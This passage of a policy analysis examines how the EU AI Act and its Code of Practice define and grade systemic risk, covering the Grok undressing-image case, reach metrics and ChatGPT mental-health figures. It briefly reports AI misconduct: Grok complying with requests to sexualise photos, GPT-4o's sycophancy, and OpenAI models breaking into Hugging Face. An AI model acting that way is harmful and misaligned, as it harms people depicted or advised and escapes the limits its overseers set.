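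Since Article 3(65) contains only the essential conditions, a risk that meets them should qualify even if it is slow, reversible and sets off no chain reaction. The six contributing characteristics are more useful as evidence than as requirements. Dependence on capability helps show whether a risk is specific to advanced models, and dependence on reach helps show its market impact and spread. Irreversibility makes a harm more severe, and asymmetry makes it more probable because fewer people have to decide to cause it.

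Under one of the Code's recitals, signatories who are in doubt should interpret Appendix 1 in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm and the legal definition of systemic risk. Severity therefore affects which risks count as systemic before anyone formally grades it, although the recital gives no scale. This approach can rank risks differently from a casualty count, because an assessor can give more weight to a harm that would be over before a provider could react than to a slower one that would kill the same number of people.

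The Code requires that a risk's "impact" can spread along the value chain. In the open search, a provider might use this wording to argue that a misuse such as stalking does not qualify, because the harm stops with the victim. As with Article 3(65) itself, it makes more sense to ask whether the capacity to cause the harm can spread.

### How the list changed between drafts

Eight months of argument reduced the list of specified risks to four. The European Commission published the first draft on 14 November 2024. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the draft listed six types of systemic risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated use of models for AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination.

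The drafters invited comments on open questions about this list, according to Mondaq's *EU Unveils First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The survey form, the EU AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), included a question on how the list should deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images.

Two early critics thought the list gave too little room to harms already occurring. The Centre for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, complained that discrimination came last and that the draft left out invasions of privacy and sexually abusive content (CDT, 2024). The AI platform Hugging Face argued more broadly in *EU AI Act: Systemic Risks in the First CoP Draft Comments* (2024) that companies putting immature systems into wide use, without intending harm, were the most likely source of large-scale harm and that the list missed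 this. Its example was a global outage caused by faulty AI-written code.

Hugging Face also suspected that the list reflected what large developers already measured, which would put smaller ones at a disadvantage. As a host of open models, it stood to benefit from that argument. It called loss of control a "speculative notion", a judgement that looks poor after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Its point about careless deployment is stronger, because none of the four specified risks clearly covers that kind of harm.

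The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 19 December 2024, cut the list to five by treating automated AI research as part of "loss of human oversight". It kept large-scale illegal discrimination compulsory but limited it to the model's own tendencies, leaving out deliberate misuse. Signatories also had to consider additional risks, which now included privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images.

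This draft gives the most information about how the drafters chose which risks to list. Besides the legal definition, they considered whether major international frameworks recognised a risk, whether a model provider could assess it, and whether anyone had already shown how to do so. The last two criteria favour risks that companies know how to test, which fits Carey's prediction that engineers' methods would shape the list. The drafters also wondered whether the list belonged in AI Office guidelines, since the definition has to mean the same for all providers, including those that never sign the Code.

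The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) reduced the compulsory risks to four. It moved discrimination to a list of "other types of risks for potential consideration", together with privacy, sexual abuse material and intimate images. The drafters explained that they had focused the compulsory list on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They wrote that some of the risks they had removed were serious, but that other parts of the Act or other EU laws dealt with them better.

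| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyber offence, manipulation | Listed | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Listed | Compulsory, as loss of human oversight | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Listed separately | Within loss of human oversight | Within loss of control | Within loss of control |
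| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Compulsory | Conditional | Open search |
| Privacy | Not listed | To consider | Conditional | Open search |
| Sexual abuse material and intimate images | Not listed | To consider | Conditional | Open search |

Critics were not quite accurate in calling the March list optional, because signatories had to select any other risk they could reasonably foresee if it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. However, the provider judged whether a risk was specific to those capabilities, and the phrase "potential consideration" made it easy to stop looking for risks early.

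### The dispute over fundamental rights

CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (18 March 2025) argued that a risk now counted as systemic only if the model was advanced enough for the regime to cover it and the risk came from the capabilities that made the model advanced. CDT wanted the Code to consider the scale of a model's impact instead. Its argument is weakened by the Act itself, where legislators included the second condition with the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities". The Code's drafters had room to interpret those words more broadly but no power to remove them.

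CDT made a stronger case that rights risks can pass this filter. It cited research in which larger language models showed more prejudice against speakers of African American English, even though they understood the dialect better. This risk grows with scale, as the level reading of "specific" requires. Because the wider evidence on bias is mixed, a provider should test its own model rather than assume that bias rises or falls with scale.

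CDT also argued that the third draft departed from the Act's clear intent to cover fundamental rights. As evidence of that intent, it cited the requirement that providers report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU rules that protect those rights. Under the draft, a provider could therefore have to report a harm that it was never required to look for. CDT also claimed, incorrectly, that the draft left out environmental risk, which was on the list for potential consideration.

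Later that month, sixteen organisations and individuals, including CDT, the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19, warned Commissioner Virkkunen in a letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), that providers would now choose risks instead of investigating them. Outside assessors would not correct the choice, because they would look only at risks the provider had selected.

The signatories also answered the drafters' defence that the draft built on safety frameworks "many companies are already using". They replied that only one of the frameworks the drafters cited set out to deal with human rights and child sexual abuse content in a meaningful way. This reply is persuasive because, if the list was meant to match existing practice, it was bound to repeat what that practice left out.

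Members of the European Parliament objected too. The letter cites a message to the Commissioner, which the news service MLex reported on 25 March, from people who had negotiated the Act. They included Parliament's lead negotiators and the Spanish presidency of the Council. According to the letter, they thought it enough for a risk to be significant because of its reach or negative effects, with no further narrowing by severity. A court would probably give little weight to what negotiators wrote a year after the Act's adoption, but their view matches the text, which sets no severity floor.

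The drafters' main answer was that other laws already covered these risks. CDT went through those laws and found gaps in each:

- The Act's duties for high-risk AI systems apply only in certain fields, and the company that builds such a system often cannot change the model inside it.
- The risk assessments in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
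- The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platform companies, requires no assessment of risks to fundamental rights.
- The data protection rules apply to some models, but regulators decide case by case whether a model contains personal data.

These gaps in coverage do not by themselves show that a risk is systemic, but they weaken the drafters' reason for leaving it out. A provider that drops a risk can't safely assume that another law will cover it.

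In the final Code of July 2025, the drafters accepted some of the critics' objections. They kept four compulsory risks and made specificity an essential characteristic, but they replaced the list for potential consideration with the open search and made fundamental rights one of its five types. They also added to the sources of risk any capability that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". Every signatory must run the search and so must look for risks to fundamental rights, but it can still decide that none of them is systemic.

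### A worked case: Grok's images on X

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. Grok often complied and posted the results in public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The *New York Times* estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Both figures count all sexualised images, so they overstate, by an unknown amount, the number made without consent.

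Within weeks, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X on 12 January 2026. On 26 January, the European Commission opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act to determine whether the company had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features to the platform. By then, xAI had restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, and X had announced measures to stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing.

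The Commission did not yet have the power to enforce Chapter V, but xAI had signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter. An assessor at xAI would first have asked which model was responsible. If a separate image generator made the pictures, xAI could argue that the risk did not stem from its most advanced language model. That argument is hard to defend under the Code, because the assessment should include other software that the provider can foresee the model being integrated into. Grok took the request in ordinary language and passed it on, so the language model contributed to the harm.

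The risk that a model will generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images clearly belongs on the list of risks to consider. The images harm privacy, dignity and mental health, and many are illegal. The Code introduces both kinds with the word "including", which its glossary defines as marking the minimum that a term covers, so a signatory that considers illegal content must consider both. Apps that undress people in photographs had existed for years, and a search of incident databases would have found them before release.

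The main sources of the risk were a weak tendency to refuse, image editing that anyone could use, and release on a platform with hundreds of millions of users. Among the contributing characteristics, the risk scores highly for reach and speed, because users made huge numbers of images before the company restricted the feature. It is also hard to reverse, since people can copy an image faster than a platform can delete it. The case for a chain reaction is weaker, because it would need evidence that such abuse drives women out of public life, and an image count does not provide that.

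**Testing the essential characteristics.** Whether the risk has a market impact depends on how the word "market" is read, which is disputed. On a purely economic reading, only secondary costs would count, such as lost work and the expense of removing images, but the impact is clear if the word also covers rights. The risk can also spread along the value chain, from xAI to X and to other developers who buy access to xAI's models. The spread of a picture from user to user would not be enough to meet the value chain condition.

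Whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities depends on how the assessor reads "specific". The risk qualifies if it only has to come from something that frontier models can do, but not if frontier models must be its only source, because older tools also make fake nude pictures. Under the level reading, the assessor must find out whether Grok made the harm markedly more likely or more severe than weaker tools did.

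The number of images suggests a large increase, but much of it may have come from placing the tool beneath everyone's photographs. xAI could argue that the tool reached more people but made no better pictures than before. The stronger reply is that Grok required less skill from its users. Older tools often required a user to find a special app or install software, whereas Grok followed a one-line request, and better models follow casual instructions more accurately. The drafters counted lower barriers to entry as part of the risk for weapons and cyberattacks, and there is no obvious reason to ignore them here.

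An assessor could test this by giving the same ordinary requests to Grok and to several older generators, then comparing how often each produced a realistic and recognisable picture of the person. A wide gap would make the risk systemic on the level reading. If the older generators did nearly as well, xAI could defensibly say that the risk was not systemic. Without such a comparison, it is safer to identify the risk as systemic, because the Code tells signatories to resolve doubt by looking at probability and severity. The events showed that the probability was high, and sexual images of children are a severe harm. A rule that counted only deaths or very large financial losses would have given this case almost no weight.

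The case also tests the drafters' reliance on other laws. The Digital Services Act's duties for very large platforms did apply, as the drafters had expected, but only because X is such a platform. A company that offered the same model only through its own app might fall outside those duties, as CDT had warned. The Commission opened its proceedings after the images had spread, whereas Commitment 2 requires a provider to look for such risks before release.

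### How the search goes wrong

The simplest failure is to treat the open search as a formality. A provider copies out the five types of risk, writes a sentence under each and concludes that only the four specified risks apply. The list looks complete because every heading has an entry, but a reviewer can detect the problem by checking the evidence behind it. If that evidence includes no incidents, near misses or similar models, the provider has not followed the first step. Another warning sign is the same reason, usually that the risk is "not specific", repeated under every heading with no comparison to support it.

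If a provider divides a risk too finely, none of the parts may count as systemic. Fake images of politicians, of schoolgirls and of former partners might each look too small to affect the Union market, though together they affect millions of people. The Code does not say how broadly to define a risk. If several risks arise from the same capability and the same weakness in the safeguards, a reasonable approach is to consider them together before deciding that none is significant.

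Dropping a risk because older models also pose it is a more defensible mistake, since the Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. But showing that an older model could do the same thing is not enough to exclude the risk. Under the level reading, the assessor also needs to know how much more likely or severe the harm has become. A 2023 chatbot could write a fraudulent email, but a current model that researches each victim and conducts the whole conversation may pose a greater risk. The comparison should again be with models that were never at the frontier.

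Under Appendix 2 of the Code, a provider can compare a model with an older reference model only after identifying systemic risks. If it then treats the model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk, it doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. It can do this only if it has no reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's own risks are unacceptable. So even if a new model adds nothing to a serious risk, the provider gets lighter duties only if the older model was safe enough.

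Signatories must keep a record of the key decisions in their assessment and give it to the AI Office on request. When a provider decides that a risk is not systemic, a useful record contains the evidence the provider considered, the essential characteristic it found missing, and the baseline for any comparison. The record should also state what would change the decision, such as a sharp rise in users or a new editing feature. For Grok, adding image editing to public replies on X would have been such a change.

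## Measuring a model's reach and its effects on people

The Act's definition of systemic risk refers to both a model's reach and its effects, so an assessor needs evidence that a capability test does not provide. Before xAI released Grok's image editing, for example, it could have tested how readily the tool would undress a person in a photograph, but that test would not have shown how many people would ask for such pictures or what would happen to the people in them.

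### How the Joint Research Centre study counts users

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed proposal for measuring reach in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*. They wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, to examine how the Commission could consider reach when deciding whether a model has systemic risk. The paper does not represent the Commission's position. An assessor whose model already falls under the rules can use the same metrics to judge how far a harm would spread.

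The study defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a given model, meaning that they give it input and it responds. This includes people who type questions into a chatbot and developers whose programs send the model requests, but not people who read an AI-written article or whose email a model sorts as spam. Röttger and colleagues leave out this indirect exposure because it would put almost every internet user within reach of every major model, making the figure useless to a regulator. However, the count therefore omits some of the people with the most to lose, such as a job applicant whom a model rejects or a woman whose photograph someone else alters with it, who may not have used the model themselves.

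People get access to models either through a user interface, such as a chat window, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. The study proposes three counts, each for one model over a set period such as a month:

- for registered users of an interface, the number who send more than N requests;
- for unregistered users, the number of internet (IP) addresses that send more than N requests;
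- for an API, the number of users who make more than N requests.

Röttger and colleagues do not set a value for N. They want it above one, so that a person who tries a model once does not count as a user, but low enough to include casual users. They prefer counting API users to counting API keys or requests, because one customer can generate many keys and send any number of requests.

The API count can still be far too low. A company that builds a customer-service product on a model appears as one API user, even if a million people use the product. The study proposes requiring that company to report its own users too, so that the authority can add up the figures for each model. It uses "provider" to mean anyone who makes a model available to users, which is broader than the Act's definition. Röttger and colleagues explicitly leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to require such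 reports.

They reject two sources that outsiders could use. Downloads, search volume and press coverage show how popular a model is, but not how many people in the EU used it last month. Surveys are a poor fit because the Act regulates models, and people know the product's name but rarely which model is answering. ChatGPT makes this worse because OpenAI routes some sensitive conversations from one model to another. The companies that run the models are therefore the only practical source of the figures, and outsiders have little to check them against.

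### Where the thresholds would lie

The proposal has two thresholds. A company would have to report once the combined users of all its general-purpose models passed a reporting threshold. Röttger and colleagues expect this threshold to be in the thousands, which would cover hundreds of companies. The second threshold, the "trigger", would apply to one model's users across all the companies that offer it. The researchers suggest that reach might become relevant to systemic risk only when it affects millions of people.

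Neither figure comes from data, because there is little public information on how many people use each model, and even less for the EU alone. Röttger and colleagues expect a few companies to serve most users and many others to serve few. They would adjust the reporting threshold to cover a chosen part of the market, for example 90 percent of users or the 100 largest companies. They suggest that companies start reporting several months before the authority settles the thresholds, to provide the data it needs.

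This is a sensible order of work, but the trigger would measure harm no better than the compute threshold does. The study proposes a trigger that would pick out the most widely used models, without arguing that harm begins at a million users and is absent at 100,000. Someone would still have to examine what those models do.

### Can reach alone cause a catastrophe?

Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned with bias. A chatbot influences which information its users see and how it is framed, and slight effects on each person could add up to a large effect on society. A widely used model might argue against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it, repeat gender stereotypes in stories, or give wrong information about climate change. Any reasonably capable model can have such biases, and ordinary use is enough to spread them. The researchers conclude that these risks are probably less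 severe than those from frontier capabilities, because "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes", but that they are "almost certainly materialising right now".

The second half of this claim is an inference. Röttger and colleagues establish that people use these models widely and that models can be biased, but they cite no measurements of how that bias affects users' beliefs. Slight effects add up only if they push beliefs in the same direction. That is more likely when millions of people consult one model than when they read different newspapers, but other influences on the same people could cancel the effect. Some harm among hundreds of millions of users is plausible, but a provider would need better evidence to call it significant and would also have to show that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities.

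The first half is partly true by construction, because the study sets aside models used in critical settings such as hospitals, infrastructure and finance, where a failure could be grave even with few users. It also concentrates on bias, whereas some of the harm people attribute to chatbots is much more severe. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of October 2026, reports at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting linked to long ChatGPT conversations the year before. The links do not prove that the chatbot caused any of these deaths, but if it contributed to even some of them, ordinary use can cause more serious harm than a shift in opinions.

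Wide use can also turn a very small individual risk into a large total. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, according to Digital Trends, and more than 5 percent of its messages concern health, according to The Decoder's *More than five percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health*. Suppose, for illustration, that bad medical advice led to one extra death a year for every 100,000 users. That would be 9,000 deaths a year, with no single event that people would notice. The deaths would not be a catastrophe if the word requires one event, but the Act's definition of systemic risk does not require one.

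A fault in a widely used model can also reach many people at once, because when a company replaces its default model, most of its users get the new one within days. OpenAI's older GPT-4o tended to agree with users too readily, even when their beliefs were false or harmful, and everyone who talked to it was exposed to this fault. The study's claim is therefore most convincing for gradual bias in everyday use, and an assessor should not rely on it to rule out severe harm from a popular model.

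### 10,000 businesses or 45 million people

Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. The Commission must also consider the number of registered end-users, but the Annex gives no figure for them. The presumption applies only to the internal-market criterion and does not by itself give a model systemic-risk status.

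The AI Act's threshold of 10,000 registered business users and the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million monthly users, about a tenth of the EU's population, measure different kinds of use. The larger number does not by itself make the Digital Services Act's test stricter.

| Count | What it counts | Figure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex XIII, business users | Registered businesses in the EU with access to the model | 10,000 | Presumed high impact on the internal market |
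| Annex XIII, end-users | Registered end-users of the model | None | One criterion among several |
| Digital Services Act | Average monthly users of a platform or search engine in the EU | 45 million | Risk assessment, audits and other duties, once designated |
| Joint Research Centre proposal | Monthly users of one model, across all companies offering it | "Millions" suggested | Reach becomes relevant to systemic risk |

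A bank with five million customers and a one-person design studio each count as one business user. If a software company sells an accounting product built on a model to 40,000 firms, the software company may be the only registered business user. The presumption also depends on whether the provider has made the model available, so a firm that registered but never sent a request appears to count. The presumption can therefore miss a model on which a few large companies have built products for much of Europe, even though a model that many small firms have tried once can easily meet it.

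The platform threshold has the opposite fault, because it counts people but only as users of a particular service. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot to be designated as one (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI had reported an average of 159.1 million monthly users for ChatGPT's search feature over the six months to 31 March, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. That figure excludes people who use the same OpenAI model through another company's app.

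ChatGPT's search feature had reached 120.4 million users by October 2025, nearly three times the threshold. But it was unclear whether a service that composes answers, rather than only returning links, is a search engine, as Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) explained in February. The Commission took about ten months to decide that ChatGPT is a hybrid and qualifies.

Companies supply their own user figures. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) notes that the Commission publishes them without endorsing the method behind them. Google's search engine, for example, had 355.7 million signed-in and 424.4 million signed-out monthly users in the EU, according to Search Engine Land. That adds up to 780 million users in a Union of about 450 million people. A person who searches on a phone while signed in and on an office computer while signed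 out can appear in both groups.

Röttger and colleagues recognise that their method would count some people twice, such as those who use one model through two companies, but they call the likely effect negligible. That may be too optimistic for services that people can use without an account, where one person may have several IP addresses and a whole office may share one. The error matters most near a threshold. Roblox, the games platform that the Commission designated on the same day, reported 46.6 million users, so a small correction could take it below the threshold. ChatGPT reported more than three times the threshold, so double counting would have to have more than tripled its figure to change the result.

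These counts all miss the risk from a model with few users in a critical setting. Suppose that thirty engineers at an electricity grid operator use a model to decide which lines to switch off during a storm. The model has a reach of thirty on the Joint Research Centre's definition and one on the business count, but a bad recommendation could cut power to a region. To find such cases, an assessor needs to know which organisations use the model and for what, as well as the total number of users. This includes the customers of companies that build on the model. Under the Code, signatories must describe in their report to the AI Office how people have used the model and are expected to use it, and explain their uncertainties about how others will build it into products.

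### Evidence about effects under the Code

Under Measure 3.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories gather information that does not depend on testing their own models, including evidence about effects. Besides research and incident databases, the methods include interviews with experts and lay people, surveys, community consultations and other research in which the people affected take part. The Code mentions effects on vulnerable groups in particular. Such research can reach people whom user counts leave out, such as women who have found fake pictures of themselves or workers whose employer monitors them with a model. Surveys are a poor way to count a model's users, for the reasons Röttger and colleagues give, but a respondent can describe how a chatbot affected her without knowing which version it was.

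These methods are only examples, since the text introduces them with "such as" and joins them with "and/or". A signatory must search as widely and deeply as the risk requires, but it can argue that literature and incident data are enough and never speak to anyone affected. That argument would be hard to defend for a risk like manipulation or emotional dependence, where the harm is what happens to a person over months.

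Measure 3.5 requires signatories to monitor a model after release, gathering information about its capabilities, tendencies and effects so that they can tell whether a risk has become unacceptable. A signatory that runs its own product on the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, must also monitor the model there. The suggested methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, regular talks with affected groups, support for academic research, and log analysis that protects privacy.

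Log analysis can show what users discuss with a model, although Röttger and colleagues design their metrics as if nobody could know this. OpenAI already classifies a monthly sample of a million messages from adult users by subject, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026). Practical guidance made up 28.1 percent of messages in September 2026, and requests for information 20.2 percent. A provider that can do this can also estimate how much of a model's use concerns medicine, law or emotional support. However, the sample leaves out business accounts, and the percentages are shares of messages rather than of people.

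The Code also requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access to their models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the lighter duties for similarly safe models apply. Evaluators can then test how a model responds, but the required access does not include records of how people use it. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires designated services to open data to vetted researchers. They must also assess risks to users' mental well-being, which OpenAI must do for ChatGPT by the end of December 2026.

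OpenAI's first report on teenagers, from October 2026, shows why outside checks are needed. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that teenagers spent under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2 percent used it for more than three hours at a stretch. In nearly half the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the teenager took a break or stopped within five minutes. OpenAI presented this as a sign that its measures work, but without a comparison group there is no way to tell how many of those conversations would have ended that soon anyway. The average also hides the few heavy users who are probably at greatest risk.

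On the same day, the non-profit Common Sense Media reported that ChatGPT often alerted parents late, or not at all, when test accounts for teenagers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The test used little more than a dozen accounts, and OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were active. Common Sense Media said that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none produced a timely alert. The test is too small to give a failure rate, but it examined whether the safeguard worked when a child needed it, which minutes of use cannot measure.

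### A worked example: mental health emergencies

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health emergency. In a given week, about 0.15 percent of active users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so these rates correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. With the 900 million users reported a year later, the same rates give 1.35 million and 630,000.

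An assessor under the Act also needs a figure for the EU, but OpenAI does not publish weekly users there. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives the nearest figure, an average of 185.6 million monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU for the six months to 30 September 2026. Estimating weekly users from it requires assuming what share of monthly users are active in any one week. The table uses two different assumptions.

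| Population | Weekly users | Signs of suicidal planning (0.15%) | Signs of psychosis or mania (0.07%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 900 million | 1.35 million | 630,000 |
| EU, if all monthly users are active each week | 185.6 million | 278,000 | 130,000 |
| EU, if half are | 92.8 million | 139,000 | 65,000 |

The EU rows give an order of magnitude at best. The user figure covers only the search feature, so it misses people who use ChatGPT without it, and OpenAI warns against using the figure for other purposes, as this calculation does. The percentages are a year older than the user numbers, and Europeans may differ from users elsewhere. Adding the two columns would double-count people who show both kinds of signs, and multiplying a weekly count by 52 would count many people more than once.

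The percentages are uncertain because the conversations are rare. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, a test that is right 99 percent of the time would find 99 of the 100 who have the disease, but it would also flag 9,999 healthy people. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, so the true number could be well below the estimate. It could also be higher, since people who only hint at suicide do not show "explicit indicators".

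Even a perfect count would not measure harm, because people also have these thoughts without using chatbots. Nearly a quarter of American adults had a mental illness in the past year, according to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. In a survey of 499 Americans with mental health conditions who had used such chatbots, about half said they used the chatbots for support. Many of the people in the table were therefore probably in distress before they opened ChatGPT, and the conversation may have helped some of them.

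The harm a model causes is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. The expected extra harm is E × (p₁ − p₀), where E is the number of people exposed, p₁ is their probability of coming to harm with the model, and p₀ is their probability without it. The table estimates only E. If talking to the model raised the chance of suicide by one in 100,000 for each of the 139,000 people in the lower EU estimate, there would be about 1.4 extra deaths a week, or about 70 a year at that rate. If it lowered the chance by the same amount, it would prevent about 70 deaths a year. E is the same in both cases, and no trial of ordinary size could detect a difference of one in 100,000.

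OpenAI's test results do not fill the gap. In its evaluation of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91 percent of cases, compared with 77 percent for its predecessor. Multiplying the remaining 9 percent by 1.35 million would give about 120,000 people a week who received a bad answer. This would not be a valid estimate, because OpenAI chose conversations in which models were likely to fail and says that the error rates do not represent normal traffic. A bad answer also does not necessarily injure the person who receives it.

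Such tests help an assessor judge whether p₁ is likely to be above or below p₀. The company Mpathic had 50 clinicians design 300 role-played conversations about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the six models tested generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less obvious risk. OpenAI's prevalence estimate counts only explicit signs of suicidal planning, so it may leave out some of the people models respond to least well.

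Individual cases are the most direct evidence of harm but the hardest to interpret. Adam Raine's family sued OpenAI over his suicide. According to PolitiFact, OpenAI replied that he had shown risk factors long before he started using ChatGPT and had broken its terms of use. Earlier risk factors do not rule out a contribution from the chatbot, since a person's risk can already be high and the chatbot can raise it further. But they mean that an assessor cannot work out from one death, however well documented, how much the chatbot changes risk on average across everyone exposed.

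A provider can get a better estimate of that difference than OpenAI's published figures give. It can release a new safeguard to a random half of users first and compare how often people in each group return in crisis. With their consent, it can also ask them afterwards whether they contacted a doctor or a helpline. This would show what the safeguard changes, but not what would have happened without a chatbot. For that, the provider needs outside research comparing users with similar people who do not use chatbots. Measure 3.5 lists support for such research among its methods.

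## Grading severity without a casualty count

A provider may know how many people use its model and have some idea of how it affects them, but it still has to judge how bad the harm could be. Under Measure 3.4 of the Code, signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm for every systemic risk they identify. They first write scenarios and model how each one leads to harm. The Code covers all three steps in less than a page and sets no scale for severity, so two careful assessors can follow it and grade the same risk differently.

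### Scenarios and pathways

Measure 2.2 requires an "appropriate" number of scenarios, in appropriate detail, for each risk. "Someone uses the model to spread false claims before an election" meets the glossary's definition of a scenario, because it describes a way a risk might materialise. But nobody could grade its severity without knowing who would believe the claims, how many people they would reach and what would follow. A gradable scenario describes who acts, what skill and money they have, how they get access to the model, whom they harm and what would stop them.

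The glossary of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes the outside attackers who might try to steal a model as roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The Code gives no figures for the harm that might follow. Assessors can also describe the people who might misuse a model by their number, experience, time and budget.

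Vague scenarios also reduce a provider's other duties, so reviewers should read the scenarios before the grades. The Code requires testers to get at least as much out of the model as the misusers in the scenario could, so a scenario about a lone amateur justifies weaker tests than one about a well-funded group. A provider can treat a new model as "similarly safe" to an older one only if it foresees no materially different scenario, and a provider with two vague scenarios will rarely foresee one.

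Most risks need more than one scenario. An attack that shuts down a hospital's booking system for a day and one that cuts power to a region both count as cyber offence, but a single grade would not describe either accurately. Separate grades for at least one typical scenario and one severe but credible scenario are more informative.

Measure 3.3 then requires signatories to model the risk by specifying the pathways through which it might materialise. They must use state-of-the-art methods and take account of their findings from research, testing and monitoring. Suppose an attack has four steps, and a group working without the AI model has a 50, 20, 50 and 40 percent chance of completing each step once it has completed the one before. The group's overall chance is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 2 percent. If the AI model raises the second chance from 20 to 40 percent, the overall chance doubles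 to 4 percent. If it raises the first from 50 to 60 percent, the overall chance rises only to 2.4 percent.

Such a calculation shows where the model's help matters most, but the inputs are usually experts' guesses, and multiplying the chances also multiplies the errors. If the experts overstate each of the four chances by a quarter, the result is about 2.4 times what it should be. Some steps in the pathway also affect severity. For example, how soon the authorities notice an attack helps determine how many people are harmed.

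### Words, grids and euros

Measure 3.4 allows a signatory to express its estimate in any adequate format, such as a risk score, a risk matrix or a probability distribution, with or without numbers. The Code's examples are a verbal score such as "moderate" or "critical", a verbal matrix that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a numerical matrix that combines a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. The numerical example uses letters in place of figures, so even that example does not indicate how much damage counts as severe.

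Verbal ratings suit risks with little evidence, and they can describe harm to dignity or democracy as easily as harm to property. But one company may rate a harm "high" that another rates "moderate". A single rating such as "critical" also doesn't show whether a harm would be very severe or is only very likely.

A matrix keeps probability and severity separate, but its cells can be very wide. A cell for a yearly probability of 0.1 to 1 percent and damage of €1 billion to €10 billion covers expected losses from €1 million to €100 million a year, so the expected losses of two risks in it can differ a hundredfold. The cell for 1 to 10 percent and €100 million to €1 billion covers the same range, so a risk there can have the same expected loss as one in the first cell, even if only one of them could ruin a country's hospitals or banks.

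A probability distribution shows extreme losses better. An assessor might estimate a 90 percent chance that an attack, if it succeeded, would cost less than €50 million and a 1 percent chance that it would cost more than €5 billion. Such estimates are useful for cyberattacks and outages because insurers and victims have records of past losses. For a risk that has never materialised, the distribution would look precise but be based on opinion.

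Euros work well for measuring financial losses. Governments also put a price on preventing a death when they decide whether a safer road is worth building, so deaths can be roughly converted into euros too. There is no accepted price for a stolen election or a fake sexual image of a schoolgirl. A provider that grades everything in euros measures these harms by their side effects, such as lost working days or the cost of removing the images. It is better to use money or head counts where there is evidence for them and defined words for the rest, without converting one into the other.

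### What makes a harm severe

EU law on online platforms has the same gap. Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks at least once a year, and before they introduce features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must consider the "severity and probability" of each risk, but the law does not define systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues sort the risks it lists into four categories: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health and minors, including serious physical and mental harm.

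Recital 79 suggests that platforms judge severity by considering whether a harm could affect many people, whether it might be irreversible, and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation. Recital 117, in the Council of the EU's copy of the law, lists similar factors for setting fines, including the gravity and duration of the violation and, where relevant, the number of users affected. Those factors apply after a company has broken the rules, but an assessor can also use duration, which recital 79 leaves out.

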